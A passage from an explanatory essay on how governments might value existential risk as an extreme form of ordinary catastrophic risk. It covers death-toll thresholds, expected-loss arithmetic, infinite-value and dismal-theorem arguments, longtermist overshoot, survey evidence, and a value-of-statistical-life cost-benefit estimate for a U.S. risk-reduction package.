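# Treating existential risk as an extreme form of ordinary catastrophic risk in public policy

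## Existential, catastrophic and ordinary risk

An existential risk is the chance of an event that would cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence are common candidates. Governments also spend money every year on much smaller dangers, such as floods, earthquakes, epidemics and industrial accidents, and have established ways to measure and price them and to decide who should prepare. An official with a fixed budget may have to divide it between flood defences, vaccine stockpiles and research into a danger that might end humanity. To do that sensibly, the official needs some way to compare the three.

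Some writers hold that human extinction would be an infinite or near-infinite loss. On that view, extinction outweighs any smaller disaster automatically, which doesn't help officials decide how much to spend on preventing it. An alternative is to treat existential risk as the far end of a range that begins with ordinary disasters. "Bridging" here means justifying, measuring or managing an existential risk through its connection to smaller disasters. People have appealed to several different connections, and whether bridging works depends on which one they mean.

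### Definitions and thresholds

Ordinary catastrophic risk is at the less extreme end of the range. "Ordinary" here means only that governments already plan for such disasters. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022), a catastrophic incident may be one that rapidly exceeds the resources of state and local authorities, or that interrupts government badly enough to threaten national security. A large hurricane can meet this definition.

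A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large share of humanity, but there is no agreement on how large. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations disaster risk office, traces the most widely used definition to Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who set the threshold at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in economic losses. The review itself adopts the threshold the Global Challenges Foundation proposed in 2016, which is the death of 10% of the world's population. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) requires 25%, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, and uses the 10% threshold for what it calls global decimation. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley) counts only events that kill at least 5 billion people, 500 times Bostrom and Ćirković's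 figure.

None of these thresholds is a natural boundary, and Kemp and colleagues concede that theirs are partly arbitrary. The choice still matters because it determines how many past catastrophes we can learn from. Covid-19 killed up to 20 million people on the upper estimates that Sundaram and Mani cite, and the 1918 influenza killed at most 100 million, about 5.4% of everyone then alive. On those estimates, both pass the 10-million threshold but fall short of 10% of the population. The Black Death did reach 10%, but no recorded event has killed 5 billion people.

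An estimate made under one definition can't be used for another either. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5%, and the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe in that time at about 0.1%, a fiftieth as high.

Extinction is the narrowest of the terms. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, the economist Robin Hanson (2007) assumes for the sake of analysis that a hundred survivors living close together might be enough for humanity to recover. He estimates that their descendants could regain today's population and productivity within about twenty thousand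 years of restarting farming. On those assumptions, a disaster that killed all but a hundred people might not be an existential catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley explicitly exclude from existential catastrophes any disaster from which humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia.

An existential catastrophe need not kill everyone, or even very many people. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives three examples. A nuclear war or pandemic could leave a small population at subsistence level that never regains advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime could take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change could permanently shrink the number of people the Earth can support. Greaves takes premature extinction as a benchmark and counts any event that is about as bad, or worse, as an existential catastrophe.

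This definition depends heavily on permanence, which nobody can observe at the time. A world dictatorship that looked permanent might fall after thirty years, and Greaves notes that an observer writing soon after the takeover could not be certain either way. The U.S. Code avoids this problem by defining "existential risk" as only the potential for human extinction. Its broader term, "global catastrophic risk", covers events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide, without specifying a death toll. A permanent world dictatorship is therefore an existential catastrophe for Greaves but at most a global catastrophic one under the statute.

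The range from ordinary to existential risk is also a range of single events, ordered by size. In this literature, an existential catastrophe takes one decisive event, several at the same time, or a connected chain. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* explains that many independent small events do not amount to one. Road deaths, for example, do not move along the range as they accumulate from year to year.

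### Expected loss

To compare a flood with something that has never happened, an official needs a common measure. The usual one is expected loss: the probability of each outcome multiplied by its harm, added up over all outcomes. The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, offers a simple case. Suppose that a tsunami as destructive as the one in the Indian Ocean in 2004 comes once a century on average and kills 250,000 people. The expected loss is

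250,000 deaths × 1/100 per year = 2,500 deaths per year.

Now take an invented danger with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all of the roughly 8 billion people alive:

8,000,000,000 deaths × 1/1,000,000 per year = 8,000 deaths per year.

That is more than three times the figure for the tsunami, although in almost every year the second danger kills nobody.

Adding up expected harm matters when a hazard comes in many sizes. In *The Big One*, Parson (2007) puts expected deaths from asteroid impacts of every size at 1,000 to 10,000 a year in total, nearly all of them from the largest and rarest impacts. The period over which a risk is measured also matters. The US Army Corps of Engineers had put the chance of the flood that struck New Orleans in 2005 at 0.33% a year. In *Public policy towards catastrophe*, Posner (2008) points out that this comes to almost 10% over thirty years.

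Cost-benefit analysis and risk registers are the two standard ways governments use figures like these. Cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's costs with the money value of its benefits. It values lives using the value of a statistical life, which is the money value of preventing one expected death. A risk register lists the dangers a government faces and estimates the likelihood and impact of each.

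Posner judges that public education, a warning system and better emergency response would probably have cost less than the expected losses from tsunamis. Moving people away from the coast would save more lives, but in most places it would cost more than the losses it prevented. A year's spending on protection has to be compared with a year's expected loss of 2,500 deaths, though it is easy to compare it with the tsunami's full toll of 250,000 by mistake.

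### Four claims about the connection

The claim that existential risks are continuous with ordinary ones may be about valuation, statistical extrapolation, escalation or government procedure. None of these claims implies another, so one can be true of a hazard while another is false.

Valuation is the claim that the harms of small and extreme events fit on one scale. This is straightforward for deaths among people now alive, as the figures of 2,500 and 8,000 show, and it requires no assumption about how the two dangers are related. Other harms are harder to compare. Greaves observes that the deaths in the 2004 tsunami are naturally part of what people mean by the event, whereas most of the value lost in an existential catastrophe is spread over the whole of the future. A count of deaths captures little of that loss. Hanson remarks that someone who cared only about the expected number of people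 killed would hardly mind whether a disaster killed 99% of the population or 99.9%. Counting only deaths would also put the harm of a permanent dictatorship that took power without bloodshed close to zero.

Extrapolation treats the frequency of small events as evidence about the frequency of extreme ones. Hanson reports that the severity of many kinds of disaster seems to follow a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a given size falls as a fixed power of that size. If the pattern holds for even the largest events, they account for most of the expected deaths from wars and earthquakes. By contrast, windstorms and car accidents become rare so quickly with size that planners can ignore the giant ones. Hanson cautions that the fitted curves apply only within the range of sizes that the data cover, and the events of most interest here lie outside it.

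According to the escalation argument, a small event can itself grow into an extreme one. Hanson compares this to a staircase, where the main reason to be careful is that the first slip may cause a second, and so on to the bottom. Large wars and plagues often start as small ones that go wrong.

Escalation means that a small disaster grows into a large one, while extrapolation means estimating the rate of large disasters from the record of smaller ones. The two are easy to confuse because wars and plagues seem to support both. Asteroids support only extrapolation. Small asteroids strike far more often than large ones, and the record of past impacts helps astronomers estimate how often large ones strike, but a small asteroid never turns into a large one. Nuclear war is close to the opposite case. There is no series of past nuclear exchanges to extrapolate from, but a crisis or a false alarm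 could start a nuclear war, so Shulman and Thornley treat near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence about the risk.

The procedural claim is that the same policies and offices can deal with both ordinary and existential risks. Pandemics fit this claim well. Baum (2015) notes in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* that public health infrastructure already responds to outbreaks of all sizes, so improving it can be justified without first settling how bad a pandemic could get.

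But a measure that suits small events can be wrong for large ones. Hanson's plainest example is that people in a large building with a small fire should stay put until told to move, which was bad advice at the World Trade Center. Nuclear weapons may pose the same problem, because letting nations have them can discourage small wars and encourage large ones. Baum makes the converse point that immediate nuclear disarmament might lower the risk of a global catastrophe while making smaller conflicts more common. War is perhaps the hazard to which the arguments from extrapolation and escalation best apply, yet a defence ministry that did well at preventing small conflicts could be making the extreme one more likely.

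### Where the idea came from

Posner's book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) was mainly about valuation. It argued that cost-benefit analysis could help with four dangers: asteroid impacts, a runaway accident in a particle accelerator, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. Posner was a founder of the law-and-economics movement, which had often cautioned against regulation. Wiener (2005), in *Book Reviews*, called the book a bold experiment in using cost-benefit analysis to argue for government intervention.

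Posner's book paid little attention to smaller disasters. Wiener reports that Posner did not count even a pandemic on the scale of 1918 as a true catastrophe, and according to Parson the book quickly set aside earthquakes, volcanoes and natural pandemics as not big enough. Posner linked small and large risks through a common method of pricing, and hardly used small events as evidence about large ones. Parson doubted that this common method added much to the argument. He was persuaded that each danger should be taken more seriously, but thought that the case rested on separate arguments for each one, and that the shared framework left some fundamental problems unresolved.

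Hanson's 2008 chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* supplied the statistical claim that, for disasters such as wars and earthquakes, most of the expected harm comes from the largest events. Hanson argued that anyone willing to put effort into the small ones should therefore be willing to put far more into the largest. He described the analysis as very crude and initial.

Baum accepted that the far future gives people a strong reason to prevent catastrophes, but asked how much of the work of prevention depends on persuading them of this. Many people are not persuaded. One study he cites found that people discounted lives saved twenty years from now at 25% a year, which makes one life saved today worth about 87 saved then. Baum argued that most of the useful actions can be justified on other grounds. Nearly all the identified catastrophes could happen soon enough to hurt people now alive,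 and many precautions also have unrelated benefits. More efficient buildings, for example, save their owners money.

Baum concluded that a large majority of the total risk could probably be reduced without mentioning the far future. He based this judgement on a survey of possible actions and listed a quantitative version as future work. He also named measures that might be impossible to justify without appealing to the far future, such as permanently blockading island nations to keep out disease or giving up a promising technology altogether. Shulman and Thornley, who cite both Posner and Baum as precedents, later combined the two approaches. They argue that governments following standard cost-benefit analysis would do much more to prevent catastrophes, even if future generations did not matter at all.

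## Why infinite stakes leave governments without guidance

Baum and Barrett (2018) set out the argument for treating human extinction as an infinite loss in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*. The Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years, so if a catastrophe ended humanity this century, we would lose whatever those years would have held. The loss would be larger still if people would otherwise have settled space or made some radical technological advance. It might even have no upper limit. Physicists cannot yet say whether a civilisation could last forever in this universe or find a way into another, and as long as nobody can rule out an endless future, its probability is above zero.

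Any positive number multiplied by infinity is infinity, so even a tiny chance of an endless future makes the expected loss from a global catastrophe infinite. Baum and Barrett conclude that work to reduce the risk has, "at least arguably", infinite expected value.

### An order of priority without a budget

Suppose that one programme would lower the chance of extinction by one in ten and another would lower it by one in a billion. Their expected values are

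1/10 × ∞ = ∞

1/1,000,000,000 × ∞ = ∞

By this measure the two programmes are equally good, although the first is a hundred million times as effective. Costs make no difference either, since subtracting $1 million or $50 trillion from infinity leaves infinity.

Appealing to infinite value doesn't even set existential risks apart from other risks, which is usually the reason for doing it. Baum and Barrett point out that a small loss can also become infinite if it persists forever, and that a disaster that kills only a few people might have some permanent effect. They leave open whether it is better to save one person for certain or to take a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing extinction. An official who used infinite values to rank extinction above other risks could therefore find that road deaths rank equally high.

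The obvious repair is to rank actions by how much they change the probability. Baum and Barrett adapt a formula of Barrett's for this:

cost-effectiveness = (reduction in the probability of catastrophe × severity of catastrophe) / cost

If a government is comparing ways to prevent the same catastrophe, the severity is the same for each and cancels out, so the government can rank them without deciding how bad extinction would be. Suppose one project costs $1 billion and lowers the risk by one in 10,000, while another costs $10 million and lowers it by one in 100,000. The second reduces risk ten times as much per dollar, so it ranks first.

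Baum and Barrett mention two difficulties. The formula treats all global catastrophes as equally severe, which they are not. It is also unclear whether the severity cancels if it is infinite, because infinity divided by infinity has no definite value. The second difficulty can probably be avoided by skipping the division and adopting the rule that, of two actions with infinite expected value, the one more likely to succeed is preferable. Most people would accept that rule anyway.

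The repair can't set a limit on spending. Baum and Barrett compare the task to packing a knapsack with the most valuable set of things that will fit. Somebody still has to decide how big the knapsack is. If the severity is finite, the formula helps with that too, because a government can go down the list and stop when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar's worth of expected harm. If the severity is infinite, the government never reaches that point. A project that costs $10 trillion and lowers the risk by one in a trillion goes near the bottom of the list, but by the formula it is still worth doing. The finance ministry would have to set the budget on some other basis.

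### Pascal's wager and opposed infinities

Ranking by probability also assumes that officials know whether each action raises or lowers the risk. Philosophers have discussed this problem in connection with Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that people should try to believe in God because the reward, if God exists, is eternal bliss. *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall 2017) applies the standard objections to the wager to climate policy.

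One objection to Pascal's wager comes from the philosopher Alan Hájek. Someone who ignores the wager and goes out for a hamburger still has some chance of ending up a believer. Because the reward for believing is infinite, that chance gives going out for a hamburger infinite expected value too. Another objection is that there may be other gods, some of whom might inflict infinite punishment on people for believing in Pascal's God. Believing then has both an infinite expected gain and an infinite expected loss, and infinity minus infinity is undefined.

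Rendall imagines a United States government that tears up its climate commitments and burns as much fossil fuel as it can. This might set off runaway warming, but it might also provoke a backlash that brings the country's first Green government to power. Cutting emissions has remote dangers too. In an example Rendall takes from Neil Manson, the cuts cause a worldwide depression, militarist regimes take over and a nuclear war follows. If the stakes are infinite, both policies have infinite expected benefits and infinite expected losses, however far-fetched these scenarios are.

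The probability rule helps with some decisions. High emissions are much more likely than emissions cuts to cause a catastrophe, so the government should make the cuts. But for most decisions nobody has evidence that good. Rendall discusses an example, adapted from Jon Elster, in which television broadcasts might attract aliens, who might destroy the Earth or save it from some other threat. Those two chances are unlikely to be exactly equal. If the stakes are infinite, any difference between them would settle the matter, and the government would have to decide whether to allow television based on a vague hunch about aliens.

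### The dismal theorem

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can also produce an infinite loss without assuming an endless future. Weitzman (2009) showed how this happens in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, with a result economists call the dismal theorem.

Weitzman's example was uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. He gave equal weight to 22 published studies and inferred roughly a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 7°C, and a 1% chance of more than 10°C. Including the gases that warming soils would release raised these temperatures to about 11.5°C and 22.6°C, which he rounded to 10°C and 20°C. The theorem doesn't depend on these estimates, which reflect the science of 2007 and which he called "unbelievably crude".

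The argument for infinite stakes depends on two assumptions about extreme outcomes. The first is that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get worse, with a power law as the standard example. The distribution has this fat tail because people who estimate from limited data how widely outcomes vary have to allow for the true variation being wider than it looks. The second is that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer people already are. Economists commonly assume this, and in their usual formula the harm from losing a dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

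Together, the two assumptions can make harm grow faster than probability shrinks as outcomes get worse. Expected harm, the sum of each outcome's harm multiplied by its probability, is then infinite. This apparently implies that society should give up almost anything today for a little more guaranteed consumption in the future.

Weitzman knew that an infinite answer was not usable advice. To get a finite one, he capped the harm using something like the value of a statistical life, but for the end of civilisation or of the natural world as people know it. The rest of the analysis depends heavily on the size of this cap, which he could describe only as "presumably very big", so governments still lack the price they would need to set a budget.

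The economist William Nordhaus objected that the theorem needs stronger assumptions than it seems to. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simplified version with two numbers. One, α, measures how averse people are to risk. The other, k, measures how quickly the probability of very low consumption c falls away as c approaches zero, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail. For α above 1, welfare near zero behaves like −c^(1−α) and the probability density behaves like c^k. The expected loss stays finite as long as

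α < k + 2.

With α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, the loss is finite, since 2.5 is less than 3.5. With α = 3.5 and k = 1, it is infinite. A fat tail therefore makes the loss infinite only if the tail is very fat or the aversion to risk is very strong.

He also illustrates what an infinite result would mean for an official who writes building codes. Suppose that planning for the worst earthquake in a hundred years leads the official to ban building within 100 metres of a fault. The official then works out the distance for the thousand-year earthquake, the ten-thousand-year earthquake and so on. Usually the distance stops changing much, because the extra damage doesn't make up for the falling probability. Under the dismal theorem it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, so there is no best distance.

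Nordhaus thinks the welfare formula is at fault. It implies that people should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10^−1,000,000. Societies accept tiny chances of ruin when removing them would be prohibitively expensive, so he suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

Nordhaus also objected that the theorem includes no policies. It describes the expected loss, but a government needs to know how much of that loss an action would prevent. If nothing could stop the very worst asteroids, their contribution to the expected loss might be infinite and still have no bearing on what to do. He also argued that ancient climate records put a high but finite ceiling on how sensitive the climate can be, and that the record of past economic collapses did not have a fat enough tail for the theorem to apply. He still thought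 that analysts should watch for such extreme events.

In a later exchange, Weitzman (2011) said he was much more committed to the basic ideas than to their particular technical form. Rendall likewise reads Weitzman as claiming that the loss could be large enough for small probabilities to dominate a decision, not that it is literally infinite. Rendall accepts this weaker claim. The destruction of the planet or of humanity would be a loss far beyond any recorded disaster, but it would still be finite, so probabilities matter again and the opposing infinities disappear.

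Small chances of large losses can still decide what to do. Rendall develops an example of Weitzman's in which two advisers disagree about fire insurance. In Rendall's calculation one adviser puts the yearly chance of a fire at one in 10,000 and the other puts it at one in 1,000, and the homeowner gives the first a 60% chance of being right. The combined chance is

0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.00046.

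If the policy would be worth $500,000 after a fire, its expected value is $230 a year, more than the $200 premium. The homeowner should buy it, even though the adviser who is more likely to be right would value it at only $50. This is ordinary expected-loss reasoning, and a government can use it whenever it can put a figure on the loss.

For the largest threats, though, Rendall returns to an absolute rule, arguing that governments should never gamble with humanity's survival. To avoid applying the rule to every risk, he limits it to a few dangers whose mechanisms are well understood, such as runaway warming and nuclear war. He admits that the list will probably grow as technology develops, and asks what people could reasonably do in such a world except exercise extreme caution.

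### Vast but finite stakes

A finite figure can be nearly as hard to use as an infinite one. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, bases his most cautious estimate of the future on a billion people living on Earth for a billion years. That makes 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of about a century each. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is one in a hundred million, would then save

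10^16 lives × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives

in expectation. At $10 million each, a little less than the figure that U.S. agencies use for a statistical life, those 100 million lives come to $1,000 trillion. The world produces a little over $100 trillion a year. A government that took the sum at face value should be willing to give up eight or nine years of world output for a change in risk that nobody could detect.

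The starting figure is also very unstable. The 2017 paper *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* assumes 10 billion people for another 1.6 million years, which gives 1.6 × 10^16 years of life. At 80 years a life, that is about a fiftieth of Bostrom's similar figure, which counts lives. Bostrom also estimates 10^52 lives for a future in which minds run on computers throughout the reachable universe. If that estimate has a 1% chance of being right, it adds 10^50 lives to the expected total, which makes the Earthbound figure negligible. The expected value therefore depends almost entirely on the most extravagant future that the analyst is unwilling to dismiss, much as it did when the stakes were infinite.

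The price put on future lives is also wrong. The value of a statistical life comes from what people pay to avoid small risks to themselves. Multiplying it by 100 million unborn people gives a sum that nobody has offered to pay or could pay. Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists, by which they mean people particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, not to combine this value with counts of future lives. If governments funded every project that seemed to save future lives at a cost they accept for ordinary life-saving, most citizens would find the total unacceptable.

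Bostrom does not propose that governments spend on this scale. He offers the reduction of existential risk as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and says that other moral ends exist. But the arithmetic does not show when those ends should take priority.

### Overshoot and what voters would accept

The longtermist argument begins with the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. An existential catastrophe would then be so bad that even a tiny reduction in its probability would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. Longtermists usually want the modest conclusion that governments should do more about nuclear war and pandemics. The argument supports that conclusion, but it also implies far greater sacrifices than its audience would accept, a problem Shulman and Thornley call overshoot.

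Some measures to reduce existential risk would be expensive. Governments could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from any technology that carried even a very small existential risk. They could build self-sustaining colonies, perhaps far underground, whose residents would train to restart civilisation and would never rejoin the outside world. To pay for this, governments would raise taxes on consumption and cut spending that does little to reduce existential risk, such as pensions, much medical care, parks and the arts. Strict regulation might also delay cures for diseases.

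Shulman and Thornley call such a programme democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt and sustain it. They also think there are moral objections, but the claim as defined is a prediction about voters, so surveys can provide some evidence on it. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) ran five studies in the United States and China for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, and the results were mixed.

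In one study of 185 Americans, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". The median respondent thought that the world spends 2% of its income on this and should spend 11%. Eleven percent of today's world output is more than $12 trillion a year, far more than Shulman and Thornley recommend on cost-benefit grounds. If voters meant what they said, it would be acceptable for governments to spend well above the level that cost-benefit analysis supports.

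The respondents probably didn't accept the longtermist premise, or at least not strongly enough to pay higher taxes for it. The question mentioned no competing use for the money. When Coleman and colleagues had 251 other Americans rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. The researchers also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before it deserved first place. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, while the median estimates of the actual risk were 5% and 15%. Someone who accepted the longtermist premise would put extinction first at a far lower probability.

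The prediction looks right for the extreme programme but is weaker as a general rule about which policies a democracy can sustain. Democracies keep many safety regulations that cost more than they are worth, because the waste is small enough for voters to ignore. They have also accepted very heavy burdens in wartime, when people believed the danger was close and threatened them personally. A costly policy against extinction is unsustainable when the burden is large and voters do not share the reason for it, and both are matters of degree. The overshoot argument shows that the longtermist premise cannot by itself determine a government's budget, but voters can still choose to spend something on the far future.

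### The ethics inside the definition

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argues that the leading definitions of existential risk contain a particular ethical theory. These definitions describe the catastrophe as a loss of humanity's potential or of expected value, so an analyst has to decide what would have been valuable before identifying something as a risk, let alone calculating its size.

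Cremer and Kemp trace the prevailing answer to three beliefs: that technologically enhanced descendants could live better lives than present humans, that more happy lives make a better world, and that the interests of the far future are overwhelmingly important. They call this the techno-utopian approach. Bostrom's classification reflects it by counting permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. A society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology would therefore belong in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree, and they think it is undemocratic to base a field that affects everybody on the values of a small group. In the later book version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) add that the approach suits the interests of elites who contribute to existential risk.

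Longtermists have tried to avoid this by keeping the definition open. Toby Ord defines humanity's potential as the whole set of futures open to it, and proposes reducing the risks first and then having a long collective discussion about what to aim for. Cremer and Kemp reply that people cannot protect a potential before deciding what it is. A transhumanist may see a slowdown in technology as a danger, while other people see the technology itself as the danger.

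Bostrom's paper offers longtermists a more direct reply. A risk is a prospect that somebody evaluates negatively, he writes, so every judgement of how serious a risk is depends on some standard of value. A government that rejected the longtermist standard would still be using another one, and the alternatives also involve value judgements. Counting deaths gives no weight to lost freedom. The value of a statistical life is based on what people will pay, which depends partly on what they can afford.

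Cremer and Kemp largely grant this, since they accept that risk analysis will always be partly subjective. They propose that scientists study what might cause extinction or mass death without first settling which futures are best. Almost every moral theory has some reason to avoid extinction and mass death. This approach seems workable for extinction but much harder for permanent dictatorship or stagnation, because people must say what makes those outcomes bad before they can count them. The U.S. Code's definition covers only extinction, the easier case.

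Whether the public shares the longtermist standard is partly an empirical question. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was much worse than the step from peace to 99%, because only extinction destroys the future, and he expected most people to disagree. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested a version in which the middle catastrophe kills 80% in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They counted people as finding extinction uniquely bad if they thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80%.

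They also varied the question. Some participants read about zebras instead of humans, and others about catastrophes that left people unable to have children instead of killing them. Some read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived, even after an 80% catastrophe, and others read about a very long future that was better than the present in every way. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who had ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst.

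| Version of the question | UK public | US public | Oxford students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Very long, very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people mostly think about the victims of the catastrophe and overlook its long-term consequences. (The sterilisation result was not statistically significant in the American sample.) The figures give some support to both sides. Without a prompt, the longtermist judgement is a minority view even among Oxford students, as Cremer and Kemp would expect. But most people accept it when asked to assume a sufficiently good future, so it isn't alien to them. A government can't assume such a future. Nor can it assume that the survivors would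 recover, as Parfit's comparison does. Baum and Barrett object that they might not, in which case killing 99% could be about as bad as killing everyone.

Explaining the reasoning does not seem to help much. Coleman and colleagues gave some participants a 10-to-15-minute lesson, with practice questions, on multiplying the probability of a disaster by its harm, and told them to apply it. These participants ranked extinction against other issues just as the untrained group did. The lesson did lower their median estimate of the probability of extinction from 12% to 5%.

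In another experiment by Coleman and colleagues, people first considered a danger that would kill everyone in a city of a million. This lowered the probability at which they said extinction would deserve top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but did not change their actual priorities. The researchers suggest that these priorities may be fairly fixed, and acknowledge that they did not closely examine how far concern for people suffering now explains the results.

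### What policymakers make of the language

Jonathan Wiener, who reviewed Posner's book on catastrophe, uses the term "tragedy of the uncommons" for his broader explanation of why rare risks get so little attention. Societies can learn to manage a familiar problem, such as overfishing, by living through it. Very rare disasters provide no such experience, and they leave people without the easily recalled examples they use to judge danger. People's concern also fails to grow in proportion to the number of victims, and may even go numb. The law also deters carelessness poorly, because a large enough disaster could wipe out both the people responsible and the courts that would hold them liable. Placing a higher value on the future would not correct these problems, because they don't come from setting that value too low. Citing larger stakes could even make matters worse if concern goes numb as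 the number of victims grows.

Officials face further obstacles. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) draws on interviews, held from late 2019 through 2020, with 16 people who worked on artificial intelligence or biotechnology policy. Some were civil servants in the British government, the U.S. Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked in civil society or private companies. The researchers found them through trusted contacts and referrals, and do not claim that the group represents policymakers in general.

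The interviews covered four themes. The first, scepticism, reflected a widespread view that existing arrangements were inadequate and would improve only after a disaster. One adviser predicted in late 2019 that pandemic preparedness would follow the same course as homeland security, which Americans took seriously only after the attacks of September 2001. Realism covered the pressures that keep attention on the short term. An epidemiologist described how hard it was for public health agencies to get steady funding, and a former government researcher compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. The theme of influence was more hopeful, because interviewees thought individuals could change things by getting the wording right early. One had helped a congressional staff member alter a few words in a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to research on the ethics of one such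 risk. The last theme, governance outside government, reflected hopes for codes of conduct, research funders and the financial system.

The interviewees disagreed about the language of catastrophe itself. One said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and would strike people who work on risk as "too far out". This person thought that "tail end risk mitigation" would fit better with ideas they already had. Another looked forward to a time, three to five years away, when someone could tell a four-star general that they work on existential risk without sounding like a "doomsday prepper". A health security specialist said that when a health ministry requests money for preparedness, the treasury asks what that means and what the return on the investment is, and the ministry has no standard definition to offer.

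None of the people Nathan and Hyams quote complains about infinite value, and arguments based on it may seldom reach a ministry. But the treasury still cannot use such an argument to answer its questions. A finite estimate would not be enough to secure the money either, since the health agencies that struggled for steady funding were dealing with epidemics, whose costs governments already know how to count.

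## Valuing catastrophe by the lives of people now alive

A health ministry can estimate the return on preparedness for the treasury if it knows how many deaths a programme would prevent and what preventing a death is worth. Governments already put a value on preventing a death when they decide on road safety and pollution rules. An analyst can apply the same value to a catastrophe and count only people alive today, which gives a large but finite loss. The argument then needs no premise about future generations, which is where the longtermist case overshot.

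### The price of a small risk

People regularly trade money against small risks of dying. Suppose that 10,000 workers each accept an extra one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year in return for $1,000 more pay. On average one of them will die, and together they receive $10 million. The value of a statistical life for this group is therefore

$1,000 ÷ 1/10,000 = $10 million.

The $10 million figure is the rate at which the workers trade money for small changes in risk. It doesn't mean that any of them would agree to die for that amount.

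Economists estimate the rate by asking people what they would pay for a little more safety or by observing the choices people make. Buyers of bicycle helmets, smoke alarms and airbags pay to reduce a risk, while people who service nuclear reactors or fly new planes get extra pay for accepting one. According to Shulman and Thornley, American agencies rely mainly on studies of wages and European agencies on surveys.

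Estimates of the value of a statistical life vary widely. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, give a range of three to ten times a person's lifetime income or consumption, with an average of about seven. They cite one study, based on used-car prices and airbag rules, that estimated $9 million to $11 million, and another, based on soldiers' decisions to re-enlist, that estimated $3 million to $4 million. The U.S. Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

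To estimate a rule's benefit, an agency multiplies the dollar value it places on preventing one death by the number of deaths it expects the rule to prevent. If a vehicle safety rule would cost $500 million and prevent 60 deaths, the benefit at $11.8 million per death is $708 million, so the rule passes. At $7 million per death, the benefit is only $420 million and the rule fails. When the benefits come later than the costs, the agency also discounts them, reducing their value by a fixed percentage for each year of delay.

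### A ten-year package for the United States

Shulman and Thornley apply this method to a set of measures that the U.S. government could fund for a decade. Most of the money would go towards preventing pandemics, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories and a Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would monitor waterways and sewage for new pathogens. The package also includes research on AI safety and governance, and steps to reduce nuclear risk, such as taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert.

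They start with Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war, which they assume would kill at least 5 billion people. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%.

Spread evenly over the century, that risk is about 1.85% per decade. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people during the coming decade, so any given person would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in a catastrophe that killed 5 billion. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe this decade is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

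Shulman and Thornley then assume that the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. That lowers each American's chance of dying by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, it comes to

0.00055 × 330,000,000 = 181,500 expected lives.

At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. To be cautious, Shulman and Thornley suppose that the government pays all the costs at once and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year gives

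$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 ≈ $646 billion.

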